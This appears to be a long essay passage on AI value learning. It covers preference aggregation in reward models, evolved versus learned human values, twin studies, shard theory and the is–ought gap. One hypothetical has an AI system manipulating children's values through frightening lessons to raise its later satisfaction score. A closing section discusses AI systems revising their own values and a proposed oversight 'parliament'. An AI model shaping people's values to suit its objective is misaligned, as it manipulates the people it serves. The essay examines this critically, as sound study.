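The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a separate score for each answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that real reward models, which score every answer with a single formula, can lose some of the Borda count's good properties. Such a model can score one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first.

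The 40 raters do rather well under the Borda count here, because it selects B, the only answer that nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule rewards broad acceptability, and that critics think this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones. But the 40 can easily lose this protection. If the developers remove C, which nobody thinks is the best answer, A beats B by 60 to 40. The majority can also get its way by lying, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note is a general danger with this rule. If the 60 claim to prefer C to B, A keeps its 120 points and wins, while C gets 100 and B only 80.

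Paraphrases can change the result too. A language model often produces the same advice in several wordings. Suppose the developers add three paraphrases of A, every rater compares every pair of answers, and raters choose at random when both answers are versions of A. Each version then wins 270 comparisons per hundred raters on average, and B wins 260. A, the majority's favourite, has overtaken B, the compromise, even though no rater has changed their mind about the woman's mother.

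*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes training on pooled comparisons as an implicit social choice rather than the discovery of a uniquely correct reward. That seems right, because the chatbot's answer to the woman depends on how many wordings of each answer the developers happened to collect, which is not a fact about anyone's values.

### Remedies

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a model should estimate a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread is a sign that the ratings depend on something missing from the model's data, such as who the rater was. They tested the method on comparisons in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. The data did not include which standard applied to which pair. In one version of the method, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation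 in scores when the model was trained only on helpfulness ratings and 77% when it was trained only on harmlessness ratings. The figure fell to 53% when it was trained on both, so the method had detected the hidden disagreement.

They then judged each answer by the low end of its possible scores, so an answer did well only if hardly any of those scores were bad. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard model trained on the combined ratings preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best cautious version. The cautious version was only slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness, at 66.2% instead of 68.2%.

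This could help in the Pell Grant case, because an answer that left out the grant would get some very low scores from poorer students. But the experiment involved two sets of instructions, not two groups of people with different values. A system that judges every answer by its worst scores would also let a small group veto something that almost everyone else needs.

Halpern and colleagues describe several newer remedies, and their main results are mathematical proofs, not trials with real minorities. One remedy deals with paraphrases by giving less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. If the four versions of A shared the weight of one answer, B would win again, as it did before the developers added the paraphrases. The developers would still have to decide when two answers are similar enough to count as duplicates.

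Another remedy, the maximal lottery, chooses among answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it on average in a majority vote. This helps when majority preferences form a cycle, with one answer preferred to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Researchers have proved that, among methods that use only anonymous comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind, maximal lotteries have essentially the best worst-case guarantee for average benefit. But if one answer beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, so it doesn't help the 40 raters who rank A last.

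A designer can also train several reward models whose combined choices reproduce the split among raters, or adapt a model to each user. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation and maximal lotteries among the alternatives to standard training, along with MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to do as well as possible for the least satisfied group. It cautions that some of this work has appeared only as preprints and is not yet settled practice. Applied to the question about the woman's mother, the methods give different answers:

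| How developers combine the ratings | Answer the chatbot gives |
|---|---|
| Standard training, which follows the Borda count | B |
| Standard training after replacing the votes on each pair with the majority's choice | A |
| Maximal lottery | A |
| Best result for the least satisfied group | B |
| A mixture of two reward models, one for each group | A 60% of the time, B 40% of the time |
| A model adapted to each user | A or B, depending on the user |

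Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, assuming that the minority votes are noise. This step produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairings they win. In the example, the minority loses the compromise because of a step that looks like data cleaning.

Personalisation seems to suit chatbots, because they can give two users different answers to the same question. Halpern and colleagues mention the worry that it could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It also doesn't help on the island, where a single decision about whether the ferry stops at Nell's cove applies to everyone.

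Better questions would help in both cases. If each rater compares only one pair of answers, a population that hardly cares can look the same as one that is evenly split between strong and opposite preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels. With this information, a designer could at least find out that the Pell Grant matters much more to the students who need it than its absence matters to the others.

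### Testing whether shared values protect minorities

Some designers would aim only at shared values, and others would also give independent weight to each person's values. They disagree partly about how well shared values protect people with unusual ones, which researchers could test. They could recruit people with rare but harmless values, such as a strong wish for solitude, together with their neighbours. Two systems would then be given the same planning decisions to make for them. The shared-values system would aim only at what nearly everyone in a large sample endorses, including tolerance, and would use what it learned about each person only to apply those values. The individual system would also count what each person wants for its own sake.

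If people with rare values objected about equally often to both systems' decisions, then leaving their values out of the target would do them little harm. If they objected much more often to the shared-values system, its designers could no longer rely on tolerance to make up for the omission. The study should include many participants from each of many countries, because much of the variation in values lies within countries. It should also include minorities whom their neighbours dislike, since it is easy to tolerate someone who only wants to be left alone.

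Genetic research could establish whether the share of people whose values have a different genetic basis is anywhere near 2–4%. The answer would matter a great deal for RogerDearnaley's definition of human values, which is based on shared adaptations, but much less for the ferry, which should treat Nell and Owen alike whatever their genes.

No experiment could settle how much Nell's solitude should count against the hikers' ten minutes. Researchers could measure how much she would give up to keep the ferry away and how much the hikers would pay for the stop, but somebody would still have to decide whether to add up these amounts or give priority to whoever stands to lose most. If a designer thinks Nell's wish deserves some weight simply because she has it, they have already rejected premise (2), the claim that a value is human because of its place in human nature. Even if an experiment found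 that tolerance protected her well, that designer would conclude only that the shared-values system had made the right decision for the wrong reason.

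## Values that are learned from other people

On Machery's account, a value can be almost universal and still not be part of human nature. If people share it only because they learned it from one another, it meets his first condition but fails his second. A system that targeted human nature would ignore that value, even if nobody wanted it to.

### The belief that water is wet

Machery's example of a common trait that fails the second condition is the belief that water is wet. People have probably held this belief for as long as there have been people, and it depends on an evolved sense of touch, but it has no evolutionary history of its own. Each person learns it by touching water, and it is not a modified version of some older trait, unlike human shame, which probably is.

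Machery has to mean modification through the biological evolution of the species, as his definition implies. If being a modified version of something older were enough, the test would also admit English, which developed from earlier languages, and most moral opinions, which descend from earlier opinions through teaching and argument.

### The condemnation of slavery

In 1780 slavery was legal in the British, French and Spanish empires. In 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it, and most people now think it is plainly wrong. Two centuries is about eight generations, far too few for natural selection to explain the change. Campaigners, some of whom had been enslaved, changed people's minds, and those people taught their children the new view.

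The capacity for moral feeling may still belong to human nature, but slaveholders had that capacity too. People today differ from slaveholders in the content of their values, which they learned from other people. On Machery's account, that content is therefore not part of human nature.

Someone who wants to target evolved values could reply that an AI system doesn't need values that are learned from other people. Enslaved people have always hated being beaten, confined and separated from their children, and they didn't have to learn this from abolitionists. A system that gave their wishes the same weight as everyone else's would oppose almost all slavery in history.

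This is a good reply, but it assumes that the system counts everyone equally, and many societies had to learn to do that. It also misses some cases. Suppose a man offers to sell himself for life to a kind employer to pay for his daughter's operation. He understands the bargain and expects to be well fed and fairly happy. Most people today would still forbid the sale because they think nobody should own another person. Their objection doesn't depend on his suffering, and it is the part of the value that people learned.

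### Heyes's amendment

Unlike Machery, Cecilia Heyes counts some of what people learn from one another as part of human nature, but only the mechanisms behind typical behaviour. As Lewens explains her 2018 definition, the learning must also be of the right sort.

In *Cognitive Gadgets*, a book from the same year, Heyes argues that people learn from others what to think and also some of their ways of thinking, such as the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. If children acquire this ability mainly from adults, Machery would have to leave it out of human nature, whereas Heyes can include it. She may also be able to include a learned habit of imagining oneself in another person's place, which many moral values depend on.

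The ability to work out what other people believe and want doesn't obviously account for the condemnation of slavery. It works the same way in someone who condemns slavery and someone who profits from it, and slaveholders used it to keep control.

More learned values might count as part of human nature if we treated a value as a mechanism in its own right. A commitment to honesty leads people to return lost wallets, point out billing errors in their favour and admit mistakes, so it could be said to underlie typical behaviour. The condemnation of slavery might qualify in the same way, but only once enough people had learned it, and the acceptance of slavery might have qualified before that. Which values counted would then depend on what makes social learning "the right sort". If that means learning good values, the definition can't help anyone find out which values are good.

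The amendment also removes some things Machery includes. Heyes would exclude people's liking for flowers, because it is a regularity in what they like, and count only whatever mechanism produces it. A city planner would learn little from the mechanism unless she also knew that people like flowers.

### Fairness in fifteen societies

Fairness is a better test than slavery, because evolution is more likely to explain some of what people consider fair. In 2005 Joseph Henrich and colleagues published *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, a study of 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player receives a sum of money and offers a share to an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any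 offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

People did not play like that in any of the societies, and how they played varied from one society to another. The average offer was about 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru, whose families mostly work for themselves, and about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who go out in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of *more* than half. The researchers linked this to local gift-giving customs, in which accepting a large gift creates an obligation.

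Average offers were higher in societies where people bought and sold more in markets, and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family. Together these two features accounted for roughly half the variation between the groups. Individual characteristics such as age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what someone offered.

These results suggest that people everywhere care about more than money, and that what they consider a proper offer depends heavily on how they live. But 15 societies are few for this kind of analysis, and the fieldworkers themselves judged how the societies ranked on the two features. Offers are also an imperfect measure of fairness, since a proposer may offer half because she thinks it is fair or because she expects her neighbours to refuse anything less. In the second case, her offer would still reflect what her neighbours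 think is fair.

An AI system dividing money in Lamalera and among the Machiguenga would therefore need to learn what each community counts as a fair share, not just that humans evolved to care about fairness. Children in each place seem to learn what counts as fair from the people around them.

### What twin studies measure

Evidence from twins might seem to count against the idea that people learn their values from others. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that most values on which people differ are moderately heritable, including abstract political, religious and moral ones. He adds that growing up in the same household usually makes rather little difference to these values.

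Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who share almost all their genes, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the genes that vary between people. *Temperament and Character in the Child and Adolescent Twin Study in Sweden* measured cooperativeness, a character trait close to a value, in 423 identical and 408 fraternal pairs. The correlation was 0.59 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins.

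If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, the extra resemblance of identical twins must come from the half of their genes that fraternal twins don't share. Doubling the gap gives a heritability of 2 × (0.59 − 0.40) = 0.38. The rest of the identical twins' resemblance, 0.59 − 0.38 = 0.21, comes from their shared environment. The remaining 0.41 comes from experiences that only one twin had and from measurement error. The study's own model gives the same three figures, but with a wide range for heritability, from 0.19 to 0.57.

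Such figures do not measure how much of a value people learned. A contributor to the discussion of Miller's essay points out that genes explain why people grow two feet, but the heritability of having two feet is close to zero, because most people with fewer lost them in accidents. Similarly, if everyone in a country condemned slavery, a twin study would have no differences to analyze, so it could not show whether the value came from genes or from schools.

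A value can be highly heritable without having an evolutionary history. *The winding roads to adulthood*, a twin study of young adults, found a heritability of 0.53 for environmental concerns, well above the average of 0.34 for all the traits it measured. Our distant ancestors did not worry about carbon emissions, so genes probably affect this concern indirectly, for instance by making some people more anxious about the future or more curious about science.

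*The genetics of neuroticism and human values* (Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) found some evidence of such an indirect route. A score that adds up many small genetic influences on neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed, was associated with people's values. The associations formed a wave-like pattern around Schwartz's circle, which places compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. This fits the idea that temperament draws people towards some values and away from others, but an association can't show that temperament came first.

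*Physical and Cultural Inheritance Enhance Agency*, a twin study of people's concern to leave a legacy, notes that a shared upbringing usually has a modest effect in adults. This effect reflects only differences between families in the same society, so it can be small even when upbringing strongly shapes children's values. If every family and school in a country teaches that slavery is wrong, that teaching produces no differences between families, however much it affects the children.

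Heritability often rises as people grow up. In a reply to Miller's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes suggests an explanation that involves both genes and teaching. Suppose Alice is born with drives that would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but nobody defends such ideas during her childhood. She becomes an authoritarian only after she leaves home and hears the arguments for them. Her genes affect which ideas she adopts, but she still has to learn them from other people.

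### Can genes specify a value?

Miller was criticising shard theory, the view that people build most of their values by learning from fairly simple rewards in the brain. One argument for it is that genes could not specify most values even if natural selection favoured those values. Turner (2022), in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, compares the genome to an engineer who wants to build an AI system that values trees. The engineer expects the system to form a concept of a tree during training, but she can't predict where in the network this concept will be. So she can't write a program beforehand that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

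Turner thinks the same difficulty prevents genes from directly specifying a fear of death. A child learns the concept of death, but probably not in exactly the same brain cells as other children, so genes can't include an instruction to make her afraid whenever those cells are active. He applies this argument to thinking of one's family, noticing that someone is cheating and recognising that someone has higher status. Genes can, however, specify responses to signals that arrive at predictable places. For example, they might specify a simple detector for cute faces that takes its input from the eye and triggers a reward.

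Genes might be able to specify where concepts are in the brain if most people's concepts end up in similar places. Turner argues that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they care about others too. His first subjective estimate of the chance that evolution had found some cleverer way of detecting thoughts about other people was under 4%. He later estimated an 8% chance that genes can detect several interesting kinds of thought, then lowered it to 3%.

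A commenter on Turner's post quotes a study of vision that gives his view some support. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Segall and colleagues tested it in 16 societies in the 1960s. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari did not see the illusion. The researchers suggested that people learn to see it by growing up among the square corners of buildings. If experience can shape something this basic, we should be careful about calling a value innate just because everyone in one country holds it.

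Miller replies that genes can influence values without locating a concept in a finished brain. A genetic variant builds a slightly different brain and spreads if that brain works better, just as variants for the heart and the spine did. Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Turner, accepts this. He asks *how* genes influence values, given that they can't locate learned concepts directly, and he expects genes to account for about half of the variation in people's values.

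Other replies suggest how genes could do it. One commenter notes that animals regulated hunger and mating long before they had large brains. A newer brain can sense the state of the body, so genes can make hunger unpleasant and leave the brain to learn what counts as food. Another compares the process to imprinting. A gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is nearly always its mother, and then learns to recognise her in detail. This rough detector works well enough in normal surroundings, but it has also led some goslings to follow a scientist.

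Byrnes's position seems the most sensible. He thinks people's innate drives are complex, but their desires are far more so. He guesses that describing the drives would take thousands of lines of computer code, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. He likes a certain chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, but he doesn't have a gene for liking each of them. His genes may give him a taste for sweet things and a sense of beauty, but experience also shapes his desires. For example, he would like the river a little more if he had had his first kiss beside it.

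This dispute matters less for Machery than it might seem, because he doesn't require genes to specify a trait directly. Turner himself cites an old debate about why newly hatched chicks peck. The biologist Konrad Lorenz thought pecking was innate, but other researchers traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. Even so, pecking could have an evolutionary history, because natural selection may have favoured chicks that developed this way. A parent's love for her child could similarly depend on years of learning and still be part of human nature.

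The fear of death is harder to classify. If Turner is right, each child may have to work out for herself that death would end everything she enjoys. Then the fear of death resembles the belief that water is wet, since nearly everyone learns it from experience, using abilities that evolved for other purposes. The general fear of danger is certainly much older, but a wish not to die peacefully in one's sleep goes beyond fearing danger. It would be very odd for an AI system to give this wish less weight because people had worked it out for themselves.

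### Conditional values

A target based on evolved values can include some of what people learn. RogerDearnaley's definition of human values covers evolved tendencies to develop different values depending on upbringing. For example, people might have evolved to give more weight to social cohesion if their society was in danger when they were young. The target would then contain a conditional value, and a system could infer what a particular person values from facts about her youth.

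Suppose people give cohesion a weight of 0.7 if they grew up in danger and 0.3 if they grew up in safety, and give the remaining weight to personal freedom. A town is considering a compulsory neighbourhood watch, which scores 8 for cohesion and 3 for freedom. Having no watch scores 3 for cohesion and 7 for freedom. Ines grew up during a war, so the watch is worth 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 to her, and having no watch is worth 4.2. Jonas grew up in peace, so the watch is worth 4.5 to him, and having no watch is worth 5.8. The system can use the same rule to infer that Ines wants the watch and Jonas doesn't.

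This works because the rule specifies which value a given danger will strengthen, and by how much. It would not work for the condemnation of slavery, because no rule like "if you grow up after 1900, condemn slavery" could plausibly have evolved. The nearest candidate is something like "adopt the moral views of the people around you", which would lead a child to condemn slavery today but would have led a planter's child in eighteenth-century Jamaica to accept it.

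With a rule this general, evolution explains why people learn moral views but not which ones they learn. A target that includes only the rule therefore omits the views themselves. The designer can add the views that the rule produces, but the target then includes whatever moral views people have learned from those around them. The evolutionary theory no longer helps determine whether those views count as human values, so the designer might as well ask people what they think, as the third response recommends.

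### When a system shapes the values it learns

A system that learns conditional values also learns how to change what people want. If danger in childhood makes people care about cohesion, a system that controls what children hear about the world can produce adults who care about cohesion.

A hypothetical system runs a town's schools this year and will run its public services twenty years from now. Its goal is to give people what they value at the time. It can satisfy adults who mainly want a close community at 9 out of 10, but those who mainly want freedom at only 6 out of 10, because they want many different things. In the schools, it has to choose between balanced lessons and lessons full of true but frightening stories.

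| | Balanced lessons | Frightening lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' satisfaction this year | 8 | 7 |
| Children who grow up wanting a close community | 50% | 90% |
| Average satisfaction in twenty years | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Total | 15.5 | 15.7 |

The system chooses the frightening lessons, although the parents dislike them. It hasn't misunderstood anyone, and in twenty years it will give people what they really want at that time. This differs from a system that skews its own estimate with misleading evidence, because here the system has changed the wants it is supposed to estimate.

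A school can't avoid influencing children's values, so telling the system not to influence values at all wouldn't work. Even balanced lessons influence children, and so would closing the school. There is also no neutral upbringing that would show what people value when nobody has influenced them. Even our hunter-gatherer ancestors, whose upbringing might seem the most natural, grew up with their band's customs, and they had no views about modern questions such as compulsory neighbourhood watches.

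Another proposal is to fix the target at the values people hold on some date, such as the day before the system starts running. In the example, suppose today's parents would rate the town of frightened adults at only 4, and the more varied town at 7.5. The frightening lessons then score 7 + 4 = 11, and the balanced ones score much higher. But a permanent target would also preserve today's mistakes. A system built in 1750 and fixed to the values of those in power would have gone on protecting slavery. Averaging people's values over several decades is less rigid, but a system could still shift the average by influencing those values for long enough.

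A more promising rule is to disregard changes that a system causes by damaging people, for example by lying to them, terrifying them or getting them addicted to something. This rule would exclude a school that invented dangers, but it is less clear whether it would exclude true stories chosen to frighten children. It also permits gentler methods, such as fashion, praise and good storytelling, which a very capable system might use just as effectively.

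Evolved values could also serve as a tie-breaker. The system would aim at the values people currently hold, including learned ones, and use their evolved preferences only when current values left a choice open. This is much better than leaving learned values out, and it might stop a system from steering people towards a life their instincts would make miserable. But it would settle little in the example, because humans evolved to want both company and freedom. And if people began to edit their children's genes, designers would have to decide whether the tie-breaker should follow the new genes or the old ones.

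Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to avoid the problem by using what people would want if they knew more and had grown up farther together, but the system still needs a way to choose the influences in that imagined upbringing.

The best approach is probably to combine the rule against damage with a requirement that people approve of a major influence on their values before it begins, knowing what it is likely to do. Parents already do something like this when they choose a school. The requirement wouldn't have blocked the campaign against slavery if the enslaved people had a say. But someone has to decide whose approval is required, and children are usually too young to be asked.

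### Finding out how much people have learned

Researchers could follow children adopted as infants into another country and compare them as adults with people in both countries. If the adoptees' idea of a fair offer matched that of people in their adoptive country, they must have learned it. If it stayed closer to that of people in their birth country, genes or very early experience would be a better explanation. Ordinary twin studies can't show this, because both twins usually grow up in the same society.

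The ultimatum game could provide a second test. Researchers could run the game in a remote community before and after a new road connects it to a market. If the same people made much higher offers five years later, their genes could not explain the change. Running the game in a neighbouring community without a road would help show whether the market was responsible.

Researchers could test for a conditional value by comparing siblings who were small children during a war with those born after it. If an evolved rule about danger causes a shift towards cohesion, a similar shift should appear in many unrelated societies, including those where adults don't preach it. If the shift appeared only where schools and newspapers called for unity, children would more likely have learned it from those sources.

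None of this would show whether a widespread value has an ultimate explanation in Machery's sense. Researchers would need evidence of an older version of the value, for instance in other apes. They would also have to specify the value, because they might find forerunners of anger at mistreatment in chimpanzees, but they won't find an objection to a man selling himself to pay for his daughter's operation.

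## Whether a typical trait is worth aiming at

If researchers knew how common every human trait is and whether evolution explains it, they could list every trait that belongs to human nature in Machery's sense. A designer would still have to ask whether an AI system should serve those traits.

Machery writes that "human nature is not normative". There is nothing wrong with lacking a typical trait, and presumably a trait isn't good just because it is typical. One of his examples is bias against outsiders. If this bias is common and evolved, a system that aimed at human nature would serve it alongside parents' concern for their children.

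### The tribe and the species

The commenter who said that people evolved to care about "my tribe" concluded that a target based on evolved values would probably lead to tribalism. RogerDearnaley agreed that this was true on the African savannah. But he thinks people should now treat the whole species as their tribe, because eight billion people share a global culture, many of them belong to nuclear-armed alliances, and extinction is permanent. He calls the old habit of thinking in small tribes maladaptive. The commenter replied that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other right now.

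The idea of a larger tribe is attractive, but it depends on the word "should", which RogerDearnaley uses in three senses. Usually he means only that humans, for evolutionary reasons, tend to judge that they should do something. Sometimes he means that doing it would increase someone's inclusive fitness (their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives). And sometimes he uses the word as an engineer would, to mean that doing it will make the customers happier.

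Suppose an AI system runs a dam for Upton, the highest town on a river. Upton's residents want more water for their swimming pools, but giving it to them would dry up the wells in Lowton, a downstream village too weak to stop them. In the first sense of "should", whether the AI should give them the water depends on whom we ask, and Upton's residents may well judge that their own town comes first. In the second sense, they lose no descendants by filling their pools. In the third sense, the answer depends on who the customers are. RogerDearnaley says elsewhere in the discussion that the customers are the whole of humanity, but that assumes what he needs to show. His point about nuclear weapons doesn't help Lowton either, because it gives people a reason to keep the peace only with those who can hurt them.

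He also describes some of his advice as purely conditional. He doesn't believe that right and wrong are independent of what people think, so he says only that if you don't want everyone to die, you had better not do certain things. He expects about 99.9% of people to share that wish. One commenter accused him of hiding a moral claim, but a doctor gives the same kind of advice to a patient who wants to live. Conditional advice doesn't work in Upton, though, because the residents can fill their pools without endangering anything they care about.

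### Evolved tastes in a rich society

People's evolved preferences can also be poorly suited to their circumstances, which evolutionary psychologists call mismatch. RogerDearnaley's example is the taste for sugar and fat, which leads to diabetes and heart disease where food is cheap. He imagines AI systems asking us what to do about this mismatch. They could satisfy the taste people have, the taste people would have if evolution had fitted them perfectly to the present, or some compromise. They could also try to remove the conflict, for instance by inventing a better version of the weight-loss drug Ozempic.

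Consider Rosa, who is thirty-five and has two children and no wish for more. She loves doughnuts, and her doctor has warned her about diabetes. A system could serve three different sets of wants:

| What the system serves | Doughnuts | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's present wants | One whenever she feels like it | Two |
| The wants of someone perfectly adapted to a rich society | Probably fewer | As many as she could raise |
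| What Rosa would want on reflection | Perhaps one on Sundays | Probably two |

Serving perfectly adapted wants seems sensible for doughnuts but not for family size, because natural selection favours wants that lead to surviving descendants. Where contraception is available, a perfectly adapted woman would probably want a large family very badly. Rosa doesn't, so a system that pressed her to have six more children would be serving wants she doesn't have. Even its advice about doughnuts would be right partly by luck, since heart disease mostly kills people after they have raised their children, when natural selection has much less effect.

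Serving Rosa's present taste is a mistake too, because she also wants to stay alive. RogerDearnaley observes that societies already deal with such conflicts. They let people do as they like when little is at stake, and nag, print warning labels and shame people when more is at stake. He thinks most people want this.

RogerDearnaley's own answer is close to the last row of the table. He thinks the AI systems should discuss with us the answer we would give if we met the conditions of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), such as knowing more and thinking faster, "and also were more evolved", though perhaps they should follow this process only so far. A commenter said that this continued CEV instead of replacing it. RogerDearnaley largely conceded the point, and said that his title could have described the proposal as additions to CEV and a theoretical basis for it. He also thinks that our ability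 to reflect on our values and change them itself evolved.

He would do better to leave out "more evolved", since a more evolved Rosa might want those six extra children. Without that phrase, what the system should do depends on Rosa's reflection, and the origin of her tastes matters only as something for her to reflect on.

His answer may not help Lowton. He calls for reflection when an evolved value is significantly maladaptive, but Upton's bias does Upton no harm. If Upton's residents reflected anyway, some might be ashamed of their pools, while others might conclude, knowing all the facts, that a town may put its own people first.

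### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) apply this to AI in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. They give the example of someone who argues that not telling the truth is ethical because few people tell the truth. The argument "Most people favour their own group, so an AI system should too" fails for the same reason. Each argument also needs a premise about what ought to be done.

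Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines ought to have our values, though they accept that it would fill the gap. Most people cheat a little, and machines that imitated them would do harm. People also don't want some of the values they see in one another, so they have little reason to want machines to have those values.

Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of alignment. In mimetic alignment, a machine imitates what people do, say or prefer. In anchored alignment, designers tie its behaviour to things that are valuable in themselves, such as honesty or fairness. A mimetic machine would be about as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was mimetic. After Twitter users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to send similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. A robot wheelchair that learned from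 pedestrians to keep to the right did better, but only because those pedestrians behaved well, and it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street.

These examples count against copying behaviour, which isn't quite what value learning proposes. Kim and colleagues themselves cite research that people almost never consciously do what they believe is immoral, and instead make excuses for what they do. A learner that recognised a cheat's excuses as excuses could infer that she values honesty, and so wouldn't learn to cheat. The second objection is stronger because it applies to values as well as behaviour. Upton's residents may sincerely care more about their pools than about Lowton's wells.

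Anchoring has its own problem, because somebody has to choose the anchors. Kim and colleagues try to derive one from consistency alone. In their example, a man steals a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. He can't rationally believe that he would still get away with it if everyone with the same reasons stole, because the shop would install better security. They conclude that the theft is wrong and say they haven't relied on moral intuitions.

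But the step from "inconsistent" to "wrong" is a claim about what people ought to do. The test also fails to protect Lowton. Upton takes the water because it wants the water and nobody downstream can stop it. If every town in that position did the same, Upton would still have its pools, since no town is above it. Kim and colleagues have two further principles, respect for autonomy and maximising utility, and either could protect Lowton. A designer who used them would have to decide that the villagers' autonomy or welfare counts as much as the townspeople's.

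Their use of observation is more convincing. In some places, drivers push into moving traffic without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. A self-driving car has to learn this custom before it can tell whether pushing in would be dangerous or inconsiderate. The car then treats people's values as facts about the situation when it applies a principle, but the principle itself doesn't come from observing people.

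In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that the gap between "is" and "ought" affects every method that learns from data about people. Someone who picks one answer over another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a wish to conform, or may have misunderstood the options. Spizzirri says no amount of behavioural data can show which is true.

This conflates the problem of finding out whether Rosa chose a doughnut on a whim with the problem of deciding whether anyone ought to serve her whims. The first concerns a fact about Rosa, even if it is hard to infer from her behaviour for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. A system could have complete information about Rosa without settling the second.

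Spizzirri adds two other difficulties. First, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty and equality can't be measured on a common scale, so no single ranking can represent them all. Second, AI systems change the world in which people defined their values. An assistant trained to obtain consent may win so much trust that its users approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" could then mean saying yes, or saying yes without having been manipulated, and the training didn't distinguish the two.

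He argues that attempts to solve one of these problems run into another. A designer can respect Berlin's point by giving a system several separate goals, but the system must still choose one action, and no behavioural data can show which goal should take priority. Spizzirri thinks these problems become inescapable when a specification is no longer open to revision, so he wants systems whose values keep developing through interaction with people. That might help when a concept such as consent changes, but a system that kept learning from Upton might become more tribal. A designer still needs some view about which developments are improvements, so continued learning doesn't take us from "is" to "ought".

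A designer can still give value learning a target by filling the gap with a premise such as "people should generally get what they want". She can't discover that premise by collecting more data about people, but she may be right to hold it.

### If evolution explains our values

A designer might instead want an AI system to do what is right, and treat people's moral convictions as evidence of what that is. Evolutionary debunking arguments cast doubt on this evidence. Dale and Saad explain them with a story in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of these arguments claim that natural selection worked like the pill, giving us values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the values were correct.

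If this argument applies to all our values, a designer can't avoid it by telling the system to follow whichever moral theory is true, because her judgement that it should do so is also a value judgement. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are probably the least plausible, and many philosophers have chosen narrower targets, such as retribution, egoism or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Outgroup bias is an easy target, since our ancestors could have gained from favouring their own group whether or not outsiders mattered less.

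Whether an AI system should inherit a value with this kind of history depends on what sort of value it is. Liking flowers isn't a belief that could be false, so its origin can't debunk it. "Outsiders matter less" is a claim, and if we would have believed it whether or not it was true, a system shouldn't treat our belief as evidence for it. But evolution also explains why parents put their own children first. Dale and Saad worry that a system trained to reject tribal bias might also reject the importance of friends and family. To reject the first and keep the second, it would need some reason besides their origins.

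One reply is that moral facts depend on our attitudes, as the rules of etiquette do, so evolution can't debunk moral beliefs any more than it can debunk table manners. In the philosopher Sharon Street's version, the moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would construct from people's actual moral attitudes. Dale and Saad answer that this only partly protects moral beliefs. If someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, and the procedure would discard this belief because of certain facts about evolution, those facts still count against the belief. Similarly, Upton's residents might give up their bias once they learned where it came from, even if it doesn't conflict with any independent moral truth.

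Dale and Saad also suggest that a procedure for combining people's preferences might leave out individuals whose preferences come largely from debunked beliefs about insiders and outsiders. This rule would be dangerous because it would give enormous power to whoever applied it and, if outgroup bias is as common as Machery's example implies, could exclude a great many people. It would be safer to discount the biased preferences and still count each person's other preferences.

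### A parliament of AI systems

An AI system may also come across debunking arguments. Developers can't easily hide them, because a capable system could find them online or notice that someone had removed them. The system could then apply them to its own values, knowing that people had instilled those values for reasons that had little to do with truth. Dale and Saad think a system should err on the side of changing its values too little, because a bad argument could make a safe system dangerous, and even a good one wouldn't fix a system that was already dangerous.

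They therefore propose giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, rather than to any single member. The parliament acts only when most or all members agree, and people can replace or update the members. As a simple test, researchers could train three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. They would show each copy fabricated evidence that evolution alone explains the belief that early death is bad. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. If even one votes no, the parliament takes no action and passes the test.

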